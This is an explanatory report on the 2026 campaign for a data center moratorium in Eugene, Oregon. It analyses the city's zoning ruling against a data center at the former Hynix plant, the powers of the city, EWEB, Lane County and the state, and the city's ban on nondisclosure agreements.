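# The call for a data center moratorium in Eugene, Oregon

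## What happened in Eugene, and who decides on data centers there?

On the evening of September 14, 2026, dozens of residents of Eugene, Oregon, went to City Hall to oppose data center development and ask the City Council for a moratorium. The council chambers reached capacity and people gathered outside, according to *Eugene residents call for moratorium on data centers* (Graham, 2026), a story for the local public radio station KLCC. A moratorium is a temporary, legally adopted halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development.

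The dispute began with an idle semiconductor plant at 1830 Willow Creek Circle in west Eugene. The South Korean company Hynix built it in the 1990s and closed it in 2008, laying off 1,400 workers. The building covers about 1.2 million square feet on some 200 acres, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Data center not permitted under zoning of former Hynix factory, city says* (2026). In July 2026, land-use attorney Bill Kloos asked the city on behalf of an unnamed client whether a data center could operate there. The city said no on September 8. Six days later, residents came to City Hall seeking a moratorium on data centers throughout Eugene.

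### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The servers store files, run websites and process payments for people who may live anywhere. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, which operators remove with fans, chillers or evaporating water. Many data centers also have diesel generators on site for power failures.

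Data centers have grown a great deal. In the 1980s organizations kept mainframes in computer rooms, and in the 1990s they began to build dedicated buildings, according to the State of Oregon's *Data Centers Overview Presentation* (2026). A rack of servers in those early buildings used kilowatts of power, and a whole site perhaps megawatts. Cloud computing came next, letting customers rent computing power on shared remote machines instead of buying their own. Eugene's planning and development director has noted that by 2014 cloud services were widely available and companies were already developing modern data centers in Oregon.

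Artificial intelligence has since pushed demand higher. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and the finished model needs more computation for every answer it gives. The chips use a lot of power and sit close together, so data center developers look for sites with very large grid connections. The *Application Narrative* by the design firm Mackenzie, for a data center development in Morrow County, Oregon, lists generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) as a source of demand and describes growth in power demand on a "gigawatt scale". That document supports a developer's application, so its forecasts come from an interested party. *Tailored for Scale* (2025), by the consultancy E3, reports that US electricity demand is growing again after decades of staying flat, driven by returning factories and electric transport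 as well as data centers.

### How big 25, 100 and 1,000 megawatts are

People usually give the size of a data center in megawatts. A megawatt, which equals 1,000 kilowatts, measures how fast a site uses electricity at a given moment. A site that runs at 100 megawatts for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity.

The environmental group Beyond Toxics gave the campaign's speakers size comparisons before the September meeting. According to its *Eugene Anti-Data Center Campaign Testimony Guide* (2026), a conventional data center has about 25 megawatts of capacity and a hyperscale (very large) one uses around 100, equivalent to roughly 20,000 and 80,000 homes. That works out to 1.25 kilowatts per home, but elsewhere the guide puts an average house at about 1.5 kilowatts, which would lower the totals to about 17,000 and 67,000 homes. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency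 data center moratorium and policy framework* uses a similar conversion, equating 369 megawatts, the combined maximum demand of five proposed data centers, with approximately 300,000 homes, or 1.23 kilowatts each.

For local comparison, the city's publicly owned utility, the Eugene Water & Electric Board (EWEB), listed its highest one-hour demand as 627 megawatts, reached on December 23, 1998, in an older fact sheet for the Oregon legislature.

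| Size | Kind of site | Homes with the same average use | Compared with EWEB's 1998 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | Conventional data center | 17,000–20,000 | 4% |
| 100 MW | Hyperscale data center | 67,000–80,000 | 16% |
| 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) | Very large campus | 670,000–800,000 | 160% |

The comparisons assume that a data center runs at full capacity, but an actual site may use less. It is not known which row would fit Eugene, because Kloos's request left unclear whether a data center would occupy all or part of the Hynix plant, or need new buildings alongside it.

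### Who holds which power

Several public bodies have a say over a data center in Eugene, and they answer different questions.

The City Council writes the land-use code, which divides Eugene into zones and sets the uses allowed in each. Mayor Kaarin Knudson presides over eight councilors, who as of December 8, 2025 were Mike Clark, Greg Evans, Randy Groves, Eliza Kashinsky, Matt Keating, Lyndsie Leech, Jennifer Yeh and Alan Zelenka (Eugene City Council, 2025). The council has changed the relevant parts of the code before. In 2001 the city added a category called "Information Technology Services", and in 2014 the council created the E-1, or Campus Employment, zone, where the Hynix plant stands. The city intends that zone for firms with many employees per acre and no offensive effects on their neighbors. City Manager Jenny Haruyama runs the city's staff and can give them orders without a council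 vote on the code. On September 16 she used that power to forbid city employees to sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*).

The city council writes the code, and the planning and development director, Alissa Hunter, applies it. When a zone's list of uses leaves one out, she rules on it through a procedure called zone verification. *Request for Zone Verification Letter* (Kloos, 2026) quotes the section of the Eugene Code that governs this procedure. The director may find that a use is permitted, is prohibited, or first needs a conditional use permit or some other land-use approval. She must base the finding on the zone's requirements and on the proposed use's operations, building size, parking needs and traffic. A favorable answer would not have been enough to start building, because,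 as Kloos acknowledged on the second page of his letter, building, fire, utility and environmental permits are separate matters.

EWEB controls electricity and water service. Eugene residents founded it in 1911 as an alternative to a for-profit supplier, and it is still a public body. It has about 96,000 customers in a service area of 236 square miles (Orlowski, 2025, *EWEB signs new contract with BPA through 2044*) and is the largest customer-owned utility in Oregon. About 80% of its energy comes from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers and from one nuclear plant. Voters elect EWEB's five commissioners to four-year terms, and residents take complaints about rates to them, not to the City Council. The commissioners set rates to cover the cost of service, and EWEB puts any additional revenue back into its system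 and customer programs. Large industrial customers already pay different rates from households and small businesses, according to EWEB.

The Lane County Board of Commissioners makes the land-use rules outside the cities, so a decision by Eugene would not apply to rural land in the county. A county ban would not by itself settle what happens at the Hynix plant. In October the commissioners told staff what they wanted in an ordinance against limits on public disclosure when a company seeks to build an industrial facility (Ziegler, 2026, *Lane County Commissioners consider NDA ban for data centers*). On November 3 speakers asked the board to ban data centers (Whole Community News, 2026, *Public comments ask Lane County to ban data centers*).

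The state limits what all of these bodies can do. The legislature writes the land-use laws that cities and counties must follow, and the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) reviews local land-use decisions, including zone verifications like Hunter's. The legislature's POWER Act of 2025 also requires investor-owned utilities, which are for-profit companies whose rates the state regulates, to charge very large power users for the costs they cause. The act does not apply to EWEB because it is publicly owned.

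Governor Tina Kotek announced a one-year pause on approvals for data centers on state land or in state buildings, where she has direct control, as Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Kotek pauses data centers on state land*. The pause does not cover private sites such as the Hynix plant. Kotek has also called on lawmakers to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027, which could cover private land. Rural leaders complained in October that Kotek's pause had blindsided them, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

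### A zoning ruling, a moratorium, a ban and a utility's terms

Much of the public argument runs together four measures that differ in who adopts them, how far they reach and how long they last.

Hunter's September 8 ruling interprets the existing code for the E-1 zone. It leaves open whether a data center could go in another Eugene zone, and it did not reject a building project, because nobody had submitted one. City spokesperson Lindsay Selser made both points in KLCC's *Eugene says zoning doesn't allow data centers at former Hyundai/Hynix campus*. The ruling could lose its effect if LUBA overturned it on appeal or if the council rewrote the zone.

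A moratorium pauses new applications while a council decides what it wants. In July 2026, Hillsboro, a city west of Portland, adopted Oregon's first moratorium on data centers. According to the city's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), it would accept no land-use applications for 120 days for new or expanded data centers as a site's primary use. The moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems (BESS). Because many ordinary businesses have server rooms, the city defined a data center as a primary use if it accounts for more than 20% of a site's floor area, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 megawatts of that capacity.

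To ban data centers permanently, the council would have to amend the land-use code to prohibit them in every zone. The ban would then last until a later council changed the code again. An amendment could instead allow data centers in some zones or set design standards for them. Hillsboro planned to use its pause to make amendments of this kind, covering allowable uses in summer and fall 2026 and development and design standards the following winter and spring. In Eugene, Beyond Toxics urged speakers to ask for a permanent ban "or at the very least, a moratorium".

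A utility's terms of service for power and water cover rates, deposits, and who pays for new lines and substations. EWEB's commissioners could make service to a data center expensive, but they cannot change a site's zoning. The City Council cannot set electricity prices by approving a land use. Cities can link the two decisions. Hillsboro, for example, has planned a rule requiring data center developers to confirm that utility service is available before they submit an application.

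### Chronology, July to December 2026

- July 14: Kloos asks the city for a zone verification on data centers and other uses at the former Hynix plant.
- July 27: The City of Hillsboro enacts a 120-day moratorium on data center applications.
- Late August: Beyond Toxics and Fossil Free Eugene send the city a letter with more than 250 signers, opposing the potential data center and requesting a moratorium.
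- September 8: Hunter rules that the E-1 zone does not allow the data center use Kloos described.
- September 8: Kotek and her Republican challenger, Christine Drazan, call for a statewide moratorium in the 2027 legislative session, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reports.
- September 9: Baumhardt reports Kotek's one-year pause on data center approvals on state land and in state buildings.
- September 14: Residents fill City Hall and ask the City Council for a moratorium.
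- September 16: Haruyama signs the order against NDAs.
- September 25: The former Hynix plant is for sale, according to OPB's *Eugene building that sparked data center concerns now for sale* (2026).
- October 20: Ziegler reports that Lane County commissioners have given staff instructions for an ordinance against secrecy in industrial projects.
- October 22: OPB reports objections from rural leaders to Kotek's moratorium.
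- November 3: Speakers ask the Lane County commissioners to ban data centers.
- December 14: Tentative date for the City Council's discussion of data centers in the land-use code.

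## Why did the city rule out a data center at the former Hynix plant?

Planning director Alissa Hunter concluded that a modern data center is not one of the "Information Technology Services" that Eugene allows in the E-1 zone, and that it would conflict with the zone's purpose. Her reading fits the code better than attorney Bill Kloos's. But some of her reasons depend on what she inferred about past councils' intentions, and one provision of the code may limit how far she can rely on the zone's purpose.

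### The plant and its owners

Hynix made memory chips at the plant from about 1998 to 2008, when it was the region's biggest factory, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. The complex has a fabrication building of about 850,000 square feet, a large clean room, a utility building and an office building. About 120 of the site's roughly 200 acres are vacant land that has utility service and could be developed.

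In a letter to state legislators, City of Eugene's *Developable sites within the Eugene City Limits* (2023), city staff described the two vacant lots beside the plant as the largest developable employment site in Eugene, at 100 acres. Kloos's request covered both lots as well as the factory.

The property has changed hands three times since Hynix closed, according to *Former Hynix factory in west Eugene is listed for sale* (Chinowsky, 2026). One would-be buyer, the Seattle firm Real Property Investors, planned a data center there. *Huge Oregon Chip Plant May Become Data Center* (Miller, 2012) reported that the firm had a tentative deal to buy the plant. Preliminary plans put up to 300,000 square feet of data center space on the first and third floors, with power and cooling equipment on the floor between them. Chip factories and data centers both need a great deal of power and cooling, and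 by 2012 the company QTS had converted a closed chip plant near Richmond into a data center.

The building already had much of the equipment a data center needs. Two high-voltage lines gave it more than 40 megawatts of capacity, and its chillers could support up to 45 megawatts of load. It also had four 2.5-megawatt backup generators. It would have been larger than a conventional 25-megawatt data center but much smaller than a hyperscale one. Cityfeet's *Two Parcels Over 150 Acres*, a broker's flyer for the adjoining land, lists an 84-megawatt substation.

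The 2012 plan was evidently never carried out. Stratacache, an Ohio company that makes LED displays, bought the property in the second quarter of 2020. Its chief executive, Chris Riegel, later said the building "hadn't really been touched in 12 years". According to OPB, Riegel said in October 2025 that the company had started renovating and was bringing in equipment for a pilot production line. It planned to make micro-LEDs, light sources narrower than a human hair. By September 2026 Stratacache's operations at the site were dormant, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield.

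The status of the latest sale is unclear. Kloos wrote in July that his client had the property "under contract", but Hunter, in reply, described the client only as wishing to buy it. By September 25 the building and 197 acres were on the open market with no stated price. The listing included a warning to buyers that the city had "indicated that they will resist data center uses".

### What Kloos asked the city to confirm

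The city filed Kloos's request as ZVR 26-50. His unnamed client intended to "redevelop, reuse, and market the Property" for a data center, manufacturing, research and development, advanced manufacturing, warehousing, offices and related support uses. The word "market" suggests the client may have meant to sell or lease the site to other companies, so a data center there may not have had an operator yet.

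Kloos defined a data center as a facility used primarily to operate servers, network equipment, data storage and related systems that process and move digital information. He included equipment for cloud computing, artificial intelligence and high-performance computing. The definition set no limit on floor area, electricity or water, so a yes from the city could have applied to a modest server building or to a campus many times larger.

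He asked for five confirmations:

1. The property is in the E-1 zone.
2. A data center, as he defined it, is a permitted use there under the category "Information Technology Services".
3. Manufacturing, advanced manufacturing, research and development, warehousing and office uses are also permitted.
4. These uses may operate separately or together on the site, with supporting equipment such as cooling systems and backup power.
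5. None of them needs a conditional use permit or any other discretionary land-use approval.

The fifth item would have affected the public most directly. Discretionary permits generally require a hearing or a chance to request one, according to Wilson's (2025) opinion for LUBA, the state's land-use appeals board, in *Eugene Clean Fuels LLC vs. City of Eugene*. Zone verifications require neither, so if the city had agreed to all five items, a data center developer could have gone on to building and utility permits without a land-use hearing.

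The city addressed only the data center. Its response said that Kloos had requested verification for that use alone, but Lookout Eugene-Springfield pointed out that his letter listed others. The omission probably matters little to a chip maker or a research firm, since the E-1 zone already allows computer and semiconductor manufacturing and scientific research centers.

### What the code says about the E-1 zone

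One of the two most relevant parts of the Eugene Code is the purpose statement for the E-1 zone, in section 9.2400. It describes large areas for "light industrial and office-based scientific, medical, research and development, or other professional firms" in a campus-like setting. The zone is designed for firms that "typically have a large number of employees per acre" and whose activities "do not generate offensive external impacts".

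The other is the table of uses, City of Eugene's *Employment and Industrial Zone Land Use and Permit Requirements*. "Data center" does not appear anywhere in it. Under "Information Technology Services" it has four entries:

- computer networking, including services and technical support centers
- e-commerce, including call centers, online sales and shipping, and business-to-business services
- internet and web site, including services and technical support centers
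- software development, including services and technical support centers.

Kloos argued that a data center is "the physical infrastructure through which those information-technology services are delivered". He reasoned that companies providing networking, websites and online commerce need servers, so housing those servers is the same kind of work. He added that data centers suit a campus zone because they are technology businesses that the general public rarely visits. He also argued that the table did not have to name data centers, because the code's zone verification procedure exists to classify unlisted uses.

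This argument has some merit, because the city's own introduction to the table calls its examples "not exclusive", so a use need not match one of them word for word. The argument is weak where it moves from a service to the infrastructure that supports it. A power station is not a call center just because call centers need electricity. The four entries mostly suggest offices where people write software, sell things or help customers, and three of them mention technical support centers.

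Eugene had no earlier decision to rely on. A city spokesperson said in July that this was the first zone verification request to claim that a data center, as Kloos defined it, was a permitted use in the E-1 zone.

### What the council meant in 2001 and 2014

Hunter first argued that when the council added "Information Technology Services" to the code in 2001, it "could not have intended" the category to cover the large modern data centers in Kloos's request, because modern cloud computing and artificial intelligence were not yet widespread.

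This reason depends on an inference about what lawmakers intended, which is a proper legal question in Oregon. When LUBA interprets a local ordinance, it looks at the wording, context and legislative history to find what lawmakers meant when they adopted it, as Wilson set out. Hunter's evidence, as Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported it, was the state of the industry in 2001. Minutes or staff reports from that year would be stronger evidence of what councilors intended.

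Kloos could answer that dedicated data center buildings already existed in the 1990s and that councils often choose broad words to cover later inventions. That argument would be stronger for a small building full of web servers than for a site using 100 megawatts. Hunter's point was about size as well as age, and a category that covers new technology may not cover it at every scale.

Other parts of the code support her narrower reading. The City of Eugene's *Employment and Industrial Zones*, a summary and draft of the changes that became the 2014 ordinance, shows that the commercial zones also allow information technology services. Computer networking, website services and software development are allowed, with special limits, even in the C-1 zone for neighborhood shops. The draft requires at least 4,000 people to live within convenient reach of a new C-1 area of 4½ to 5 acres. If "computer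 networking" included large data centers, the council would have opened neighborhood shopping areas to them, subject only to the special limits. Councilors were more likely thinking of ordinary offices.

Hunter also relied on the fact that the council did not add data centers to any zone in 2014, when it created the E-1 zone and revised the list of uses. Companies were already building data centers elsewhere in Oregon by then. The City of Eugene's *Ordinance Concerning Employment and Industrial Zones* (2014) has the same four information technology entries as the later table.

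The council's failure to mention data centers is weaker evidence of its intent than explicit wording would be. Councilors may have wanted to keep data centers out, may have thought the existing category covered them, or may not have considered them at all. The omission is more notable because a trade publication had reported a plan for a data center in the same building in 2012, two years earlier. If councilors knew of that plan, they could have explicitly allowed or prohibited data centers, but they did neither.

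The reasons city staff gave for the 2014 changes are better evidence of the council's intent than the missing entry. Staff wanted a wider range of employers in the zone and expected the changes to result in "increased employment density". They also proposed removing churches and schools from the allowed uses, to preserve the land for the intended employers. If the council accepted this reasoning, it was trying to get more workers onto E-1 land, so it is less likely to have meant to allow very large buildings with few people in them.

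Another city document lists data centers as a separate type of use. City of Eugene staff, who based the list partly on traffic engineers' standard categories, describe them as "free-standing, warehouse-type facilities". The list does not control zoning, but it is evidence against treating data centers as a kind of technology office. The description probably doesn't help Kloos either. The E-1 zone allows "Wholesale, Warehousing, and Distribution", but the 2014 draft defined wholesale businesses as ones that store goods and ship them by truck, rail or air, which poorly describes a company that stores data.

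### Few workers and offensive effects

Hunter expected the proposed data center to run with hardly anyone there, and called it "almost self-operating". She contrasted this with the employees the city had expected to use the campus. On this point she could rely on the text of the code, because its purpose statement refers to a large number of employees per acre.

In the same statement, she wrote that data centers "notoriously" have external impacts that "may be offensive", such as the noise and exhaust of diesel generators. She also linked their water use to higher water temperatures, excess sediment, nitrates and PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals.

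Section 9.0050 of the code poses a legal difficulty for both reasons. It provides that purpose statements "shall not constitute approval criteria or be used to interpret such criteria" unless another section specifically refers to them for that purpose. Holstun (2012) quoted this rule in *Dennis Randazzo vs. City of Eugene*, a LUBA case about the I-1 zone, which the city renamed E-1 two years later. If the rule still stands and applies to zone verifications, Hunter could not reject a use simply because it employs too few people per acre.

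The city could answer that a zone verification determines what kind of use a project is, so it may not involve "approval criteria" at all. It could also point out that, under the code, the director is to consider "the requirements applicable to the zone" and the use's operating characteristics. Staffing, noise and exhaust are operating characteristics, so Hunter could weigh them without treating the purpose statement as a test. It would also be awkward for Kloos to object, because he had cited the purpose statement in support of his own client.

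Even if Hunter may use the purpose statement, it is loosely worded, describing what firms in the zone "typically" have and what the zone is for "in general". The table allows some uses that do not fit this description well, including warehouses, which can cover a lot of ground with few workers. In the 2012 case, LUBA noted that the statement did not claim to describe every permitted use, and it quoted a landowner's list of uses that did not match it, such as martial arts schools and banks.

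The argument from external effects has another gap. Kloos had supplied no design, so Hunter judged data centers by the industry's reputation. Some of the same effects can come from businesses that the E-1 zone expressly allows, including chemical and semiconductor manufacturing. The old chip plant itself had 10 megawatts of backup generators. A developer could fairly ask why generators should disqualify a data center but not a chip plant. The city's best reply would be that a large data center may need many more generators, but it could make that case properly only when reviewing a specific project.

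### Building size and traffic

The zone verification section also requires the director to consider building size, parking and traffic, so these reasons have a basis in the code. Hunter wrote that the city could not tell whether the project would meet the E-1 size rules because Kloos had not specified its extent. She made no finding against data centers on size, and a more detailed request could supply the missing information.

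Hunter's use of traffic was more unusual. Kloos had cited "limited routine visitor activity" in favor of data centers. Hunter acknowledged that the city normally looks at traffic to make sure a use will not be busier than the zone is meant for, but she considered it "equally as relevant" when a use would occupy an "immense amount" of employment land and generate "extremely little" employee traffic.

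The code supports looking at traffic but does not say that too little of it counts against a project. Hunter counted low traffic against the project by treating traffic as a sign of how many people work on the land, which ties the argument to the purpose of the zone. This makes sense as planning policy. In the city's 2023 list, the next-largest site after the land beside the Hynix plant was 63 acres, and most of the vacant parcels listed were about two acres. Giving the largest site to a business with few workers would be hard to reverse. It is less clear whether that concern belongs under "traffic generation", and this is probably the most inventive part of the decision.

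### How the ruling might fare on appeal

Kloos's client could appeal the decision to LUBA. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal by December 6, 2026, though one could have been filed without coverage. The sale listing suggests that the seller's side was at least taking the city's resistance seriously in late September.

LUBA does not automatically accept Eugene's zone verifications. In July 2025 it sent one back in a case brought by Eugene Clean Fuels, which wanted to transfer renewable diesel, aviation fuel and denatured alcohol from rail cars to trucks at a rail yard. The city had first found the project permissible, but it withdrew that decision for reconsideration after an appeal by Beyond Toxics, which later opposed the Hynix data center. The city then classified the project as a "Regional Distribution Center", a use prohibited in that heavy industrial zone, and the company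 appealed.

The city had reached its second answer by looking up "regional", "distribution" and "center" separately in a dictionary. Wilson wrote that the whole phrase might have a narrower, specialized meaning. The city had also failed to explain how such a center differed from ordinary wholesale trade, which the zone allowed. LUBA did not approve the fuel project but told the city to decide again, considering the project's operating characteristics, building size, parking and traffic.

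Hunter's 2026 decision is stronger in one respect, because she went through those factors, but it may be vulnerable in another. In the fuel case, LUBA faulted the city for rejecting one category without explaining what that category did include. A board member could likewise ask Hunter whether "Computer Networking" and "Internet and Web Site" include small buildings full of servers if they exclude large ones, and where the line is. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's account of her decision doesn't include an answer. Such a gap could lead LUBA to ask for a better explanation without deciding that a data center is allowed.

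The City Council could make the ruling harder to overturn by adopting the same interpretation of the code itself. In 2012 LUBA reviewed a dispute over whether a federal veterans' clinic could locate in the I-1 zone. The planning director had decided that it could, but a city hearings official disagreed. The council then passed a resolution interpreting the code to allow the clinic, and LUBA upheld it. Holstun explained that the board must defer to a city council's interpretation unless it is implausible. In the fuel case, LUBA treated the meaning of the code as a legal question and did not give the director's reading that deference.

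A council resolution saying that "Information Technology Services" excludes large data centers would therefore be harder to overturn than Hunter's letter. It would also be quicker than amending the code, because LUBA found in the clinic case that the council's resolution was not an amendment and did not have to follow the procedures for one. Kloos knows this precedent because he represented one of the landowners on the city's side. The council would be wise to act before anyone files an application, since LUBA stressed in the clinic case that the city had acted before it had a permit application to decide.

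### Data centers in Eugene's other zones

Hunter's ruling applies to the E-1 land in the Willow Creek area around the plant, at Greenhill Technology Park, and on Chad Drive in northeast Eugene. The same table of uses covers three other employment and industrial zones, E-2 (mixed employment), I-2 (light and medium industry), and I-3 (heavy industry), and it doesn't list data centers for any of them either. Two of the three allow the same information technology services as E-1.

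The question of a data center could come up next at the larger sites in the city's 2023 letter, though some may have been sold or built on since then.

| Site | Acres | Zoning in 2023 | Does the E-1 ruling apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land beside the Hynix plant | 100 | E-1 | Yes |
| North Danebo, former particle board plant | 63 | I-3 | No |
| Awbrey Lane, near the airport | 57 | Light-medium industrial | No |
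| East Enid Road, outside city limits | 55 | Industrial | No |
| Willow Creek Road and West 11th Avenue | 48 | Mixed, partly light-medium industrial | No |
| West 11th Avenue and Ed Cone Boulevard | 33 | I-2 | No |
| Chad Drive | 20 | E-1 | Yes |

A developer who wanted one of the industrial sites would probably need a new zone verification. Hunter's view of what the council meant in 2001 would still count, because the phrase "Information Technology Services" should mean the same thing throughout the table. Her points about workers per acre and offensive effects would carry less weight, since she took them from the E-1 purpose statement. The city could still object on other grounds. When it revised the I-3 zone in 2014, its staff wanted to reserve that land for heavy industry and proposed removing unrelated uses such as libraries and theaters.

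A separate code covers land outside the city limits but inside Eugene's urban growth boundary, the line that marks where the city may expand. Lane County adopted this code and the city administers it, so the City Council may not be able to change it alone. The Clear Lake area, near the airport, has several hundred acres set aside for future employers, including two parcels of 75 acres or more. The area lacks sewer and water connections, and the city estimated in 2023 that extending wastewater service to one 111-acre property would cost $8.4 million to $10.6 million.

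Within the city, the council could settle the matter for all four zones by adding data centers to the table of uses, with a conditional use permit or a size limit wherever it chose to allow them. It would also have to decide how to treat companies that run servers as part of another business. The E-1 zone already allows "accessory" uses that are incidental to the main activity on a site, but the table doesn't specify when a server room becomes a data center. Hillsboro set that threshold at 20% of a site or 20 megawatts.

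## What did residents ask for, and how have officials responded?

Residents asked Eugene to refuse the Hynix request, adopt a moratorium on data centers and, preferably, ban them permanently. The city refused the Hynix request on September 8. Eight days later, City Manager Jenny Haruyama barred city employees from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers. On November 23, Eugene still had no moratorium, and residents returned to City Hall to ask the council to keep data centers out.

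### The August letter and the testimony guide

Members of Beyond Toxics and Fossil Free Eugene wrote to the city in late August. They opposed a data center at the former Hynix plant and asked for a moratorium on any future data center construction. More than 250 organizations and individuals signed the letter, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. That total combines the two, so it is hard to tell how many residents supported it.

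The signatures are also better evidence of opposition to the Hynix plan than of support for a citywide moratorium. The sign-up page, Beyond Toxics' *Sign Opposition to Data Center Development in Eugene*, mentions only the zone verification for the plant. The broader request is in the letter it links to, so some signers may have been thinking only of Hynix.

Beyond Toxics also wrote a testimony guide for the council's September 14 meeting. According to the guide, people had to testify in person and sign up between 7:00 and 7:35 p.m., and the city would call them in random order. Each speaker would typically have two and a half minutes, enough for about 300 to 350 words. Beyond Toxics told people who couldn't come to send an email, because the council also keeps track of emails.

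Beyond Toxics also made the legal argument that data centers did not fit any of the four entries under "Information Technology Services", and it quoted the E-1 purpose statement that planning director Alissa Hunter would also cite. Using an outside estimate of 20 to 50 long-term jobs, it calculated that a data center on the site's 120 developable acres would have less than one employee for every two acres. It suggested that speakers mention Eugene's climate recovery ordinance, which has a goal of halving community-wide fossil fuel use by 2030.

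Other groups also recruited people for that evening. The Neighborhood Anarchists event notice *No Data Ctrs Eugene* urged people to tell the council to reject the Hynix proposal and impose "a complete ban". The group called it the first in a possible "wave" of data centers, although attorney Bill Kloos had asked only whether the use was allowed and had not submitted a building project.

The notice went out before the full testimony guide, and its points on energy, air, noise and water match the guide's almost word for word. Some of this material was still circulating on November 3, when Robert Brock, a member of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, told Lane County's commissioners that data centers would double Oregon's energy consumption within five years, a forecast that also appears in the guide. When officials hear the same figure from many speakers, it may therefore come from a single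 source.

### The September 14 meeting

The council had just returned from its summer break. Seven weeks after the meeting, Brock said that 72 people had signed up to speak, almost all about data centers, according to a transcript by Whole Community News. He was speaking as a campaigner arguing that the opposition was large, but his count is consistent with Graham's report, which described dozens of residents, a full council chamber and people gathered outside.

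Speakers called for restrictions on data center development during the meeting's 90-minute public comment period. At two and a half minutes each, only 36 people could have spoken. If 72 people signed up, as Brock counted, either the council shortened the speaking time or many of them never got a turn. Beyond Toxics had warned that a large turnout might mean less time for each speaker.

The council did not adopt a moratorium that evening. Councils do not normally pass land-use measures on the same night that residents raise the subject in public comment.

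The full room is a poor measure of opinion across the city, because people had to be at City Hall on a Monday evening to testify and several groups had urged their supporters to go. A statewide poll by DHM Research is better evidence of how widespread the concern is. It found that two-thirds of Oregon voters support moratoriums, according to Willamette Week's *Portland City Council Will Consider Resolution Opposing NDAs in Data Center Talks*. Opinion in Eugene could differ, though, and someone who favors a temporary pause may not want a permanent ban.

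### Refusal, moratorium or permanent ban

The mildest demand was for the city to refuse the Hynix request. This demand concerned one property, and the city could meet it by interpreting the existing code. The organizers urged people to press the City Council on this, but the decision was Hunter's to make.

The city council would have to adopt a moratorium, which would cover every zone in the city. Beyond Toxics presented it as the minimum and preferred a permanent ban. Neighborhood Anarchists asked only for the ban. A moratorium was the main request in the August letter but a fallback for some organizers of the September meeting.

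In *Data Centers*, Beyond Toxics calls for a moratorium on siting and building data centers in Oregon "until sustainability and equity are top priorities". The group also acknowledges that AI has promising uses, including environmental ones. Its position could allow data centers under better rules, which a permanent ban in Eugene would not. But the group does not say how to judge whether its condition has been met, so such a moratorium could last indefinitely.

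The demands also leave unclear what size of data center they cover. Beyond Toxics asked Eugene to ban "the development of data centers" without setting a minimum size, though many of its arguments concern very large ones. Taken literally, this would cover a small building of servers for local businesses as well as a 100-megawatt campus. The council would need to write a definition before adopting either measure, as Hillsboro did for its moratorium. A later petition in Lane County applied its proposed zoning ban only to "large scale" data centers but set no size limit for its proposed moratorium.

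### Why the campaign continued after the zoning ruling

Hunter's ruling gave opponents what they wanted at the Hynix plant, but Beyond Toxics responded by renewing its call for a moratorium. Jennifer Davis, its executive director, said in a news release that the city needed protections in place "before any community here in Eugene is put at risk". She also complained that AI infrastructure was being forced on people without their consent.

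The ruling did not cover Eugene's other zones, and Kloos's client could appeal it. The council could also rewrite the code. Sierra Barnett told the Lane County commissioners in November that the city had blocked the Hynix data center only because of its zoning and that "zoning laws can change". A moratorium would not permanently remove that risk, since it expires and a later council could decline to renew it. A council could repeal even a permanent ban, though that would require a public decision.

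Campaigners had another reason to continue because the consumer protections in Oregon's POWER Act do not extend to customers of the Eugene Water & Electric Board (EWEB), the city's publicly owned utility. Beyond Toxics predicted that data center companies would therefore look to cities with public utilities as "havens for lower energy costs and less regulation". That incentive is plausible, but developers could not count on cheaper terms because EWEB's commissioners could adopt similar protections themselves.

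The state could not offer an immediate substitute for a city moratorium. Governor Tina Kotek's pause, which covers state property, runs until July 1, 2027, unless her office or the legislature takes statewide action first. Kotek said the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium", according to News From The States. The legislature could change that in its 2027 session, but until then the Hynix plant and other private sites depend on local rules. Beyond Toxics encouraged speakers to tell the council that Kotek supported city moratoriums.

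Events in Salem showed why opponents might want a council to act before a developer appears, since the developer may file first. In March Kotek intervened to stop a data center proposed on state Department of Corrections land there. The developers then submitted plans for one on private land just before the Salem City Council held a special meeting to consider a temporary moratorium.

The need to act quickly is less obvious in Eugene, where a developer who chose another zone would probably have to request a zone verification first. Hunter took eight weeks to answer Kloos, so the council might have some warning. But after a favorable answer, councilors could have little time to adopt a moratorium before the developer applied for permits.

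### Eugene's ban on nondisclosure agreements

The September 14 crowd's influence on City Hall is unclear. By then the city had ruled on the Hynix plant, created a web page about data centers and tentatively scheduled a council discussion. Haruyama banned NDAs two days after the meeting. Chinowsky (2026), in *Eugene bans confidentiality agreements for data centers*, linked the ban to growing public scrutiny of data center projects. The timing suggests public pressure mattered, though staff may have begun work on the ban before the meeting.

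An NDA here is a promise by officials to keep a developer's plans secret. Companies may want one so that competitors don't learn where they plan to expand and landowners don't raise prices once a large buyer appears. A local government that agrees may also hear about a project earlier.

Brock told the county commissioners that companies want projects "kept under wraps until it's too late to stop construction". Beyond Toxics argues that developers use trade secrecy to hide details residents need to judge a project's effects. Brock called nondisclosure agreements the industry standard. Nick Caleb of Breach Collective, also a critic of data centers, told Willamette Week that not every project involves one but that they are becoming more common.

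The objection matters especially in Eugene because a favorable answer to Kloos would have let a developer proceed without a land-use hearing. If city staff had also promised to keep a project secret, residents might not have learned of it until the developer applied for building permits.

Haruyama imposed the ban through an administrative order she signed on September 16, Moore reported. The council did not have to vote, so the rule could take effect quickly. But a city manager could presumably withdraw it without a vote too, which makes it easier to undo than an ordinance.

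The order applies to city employees and to agreements about data centers. It probably does not cover EWEB's staff, who work for a utility with its own elected commissioners. That could be an important gap, because a company planning a large data center would need to discuss its power supply with EWEB early. EWEB's commissioners could close the gap by adopting a similar rule.

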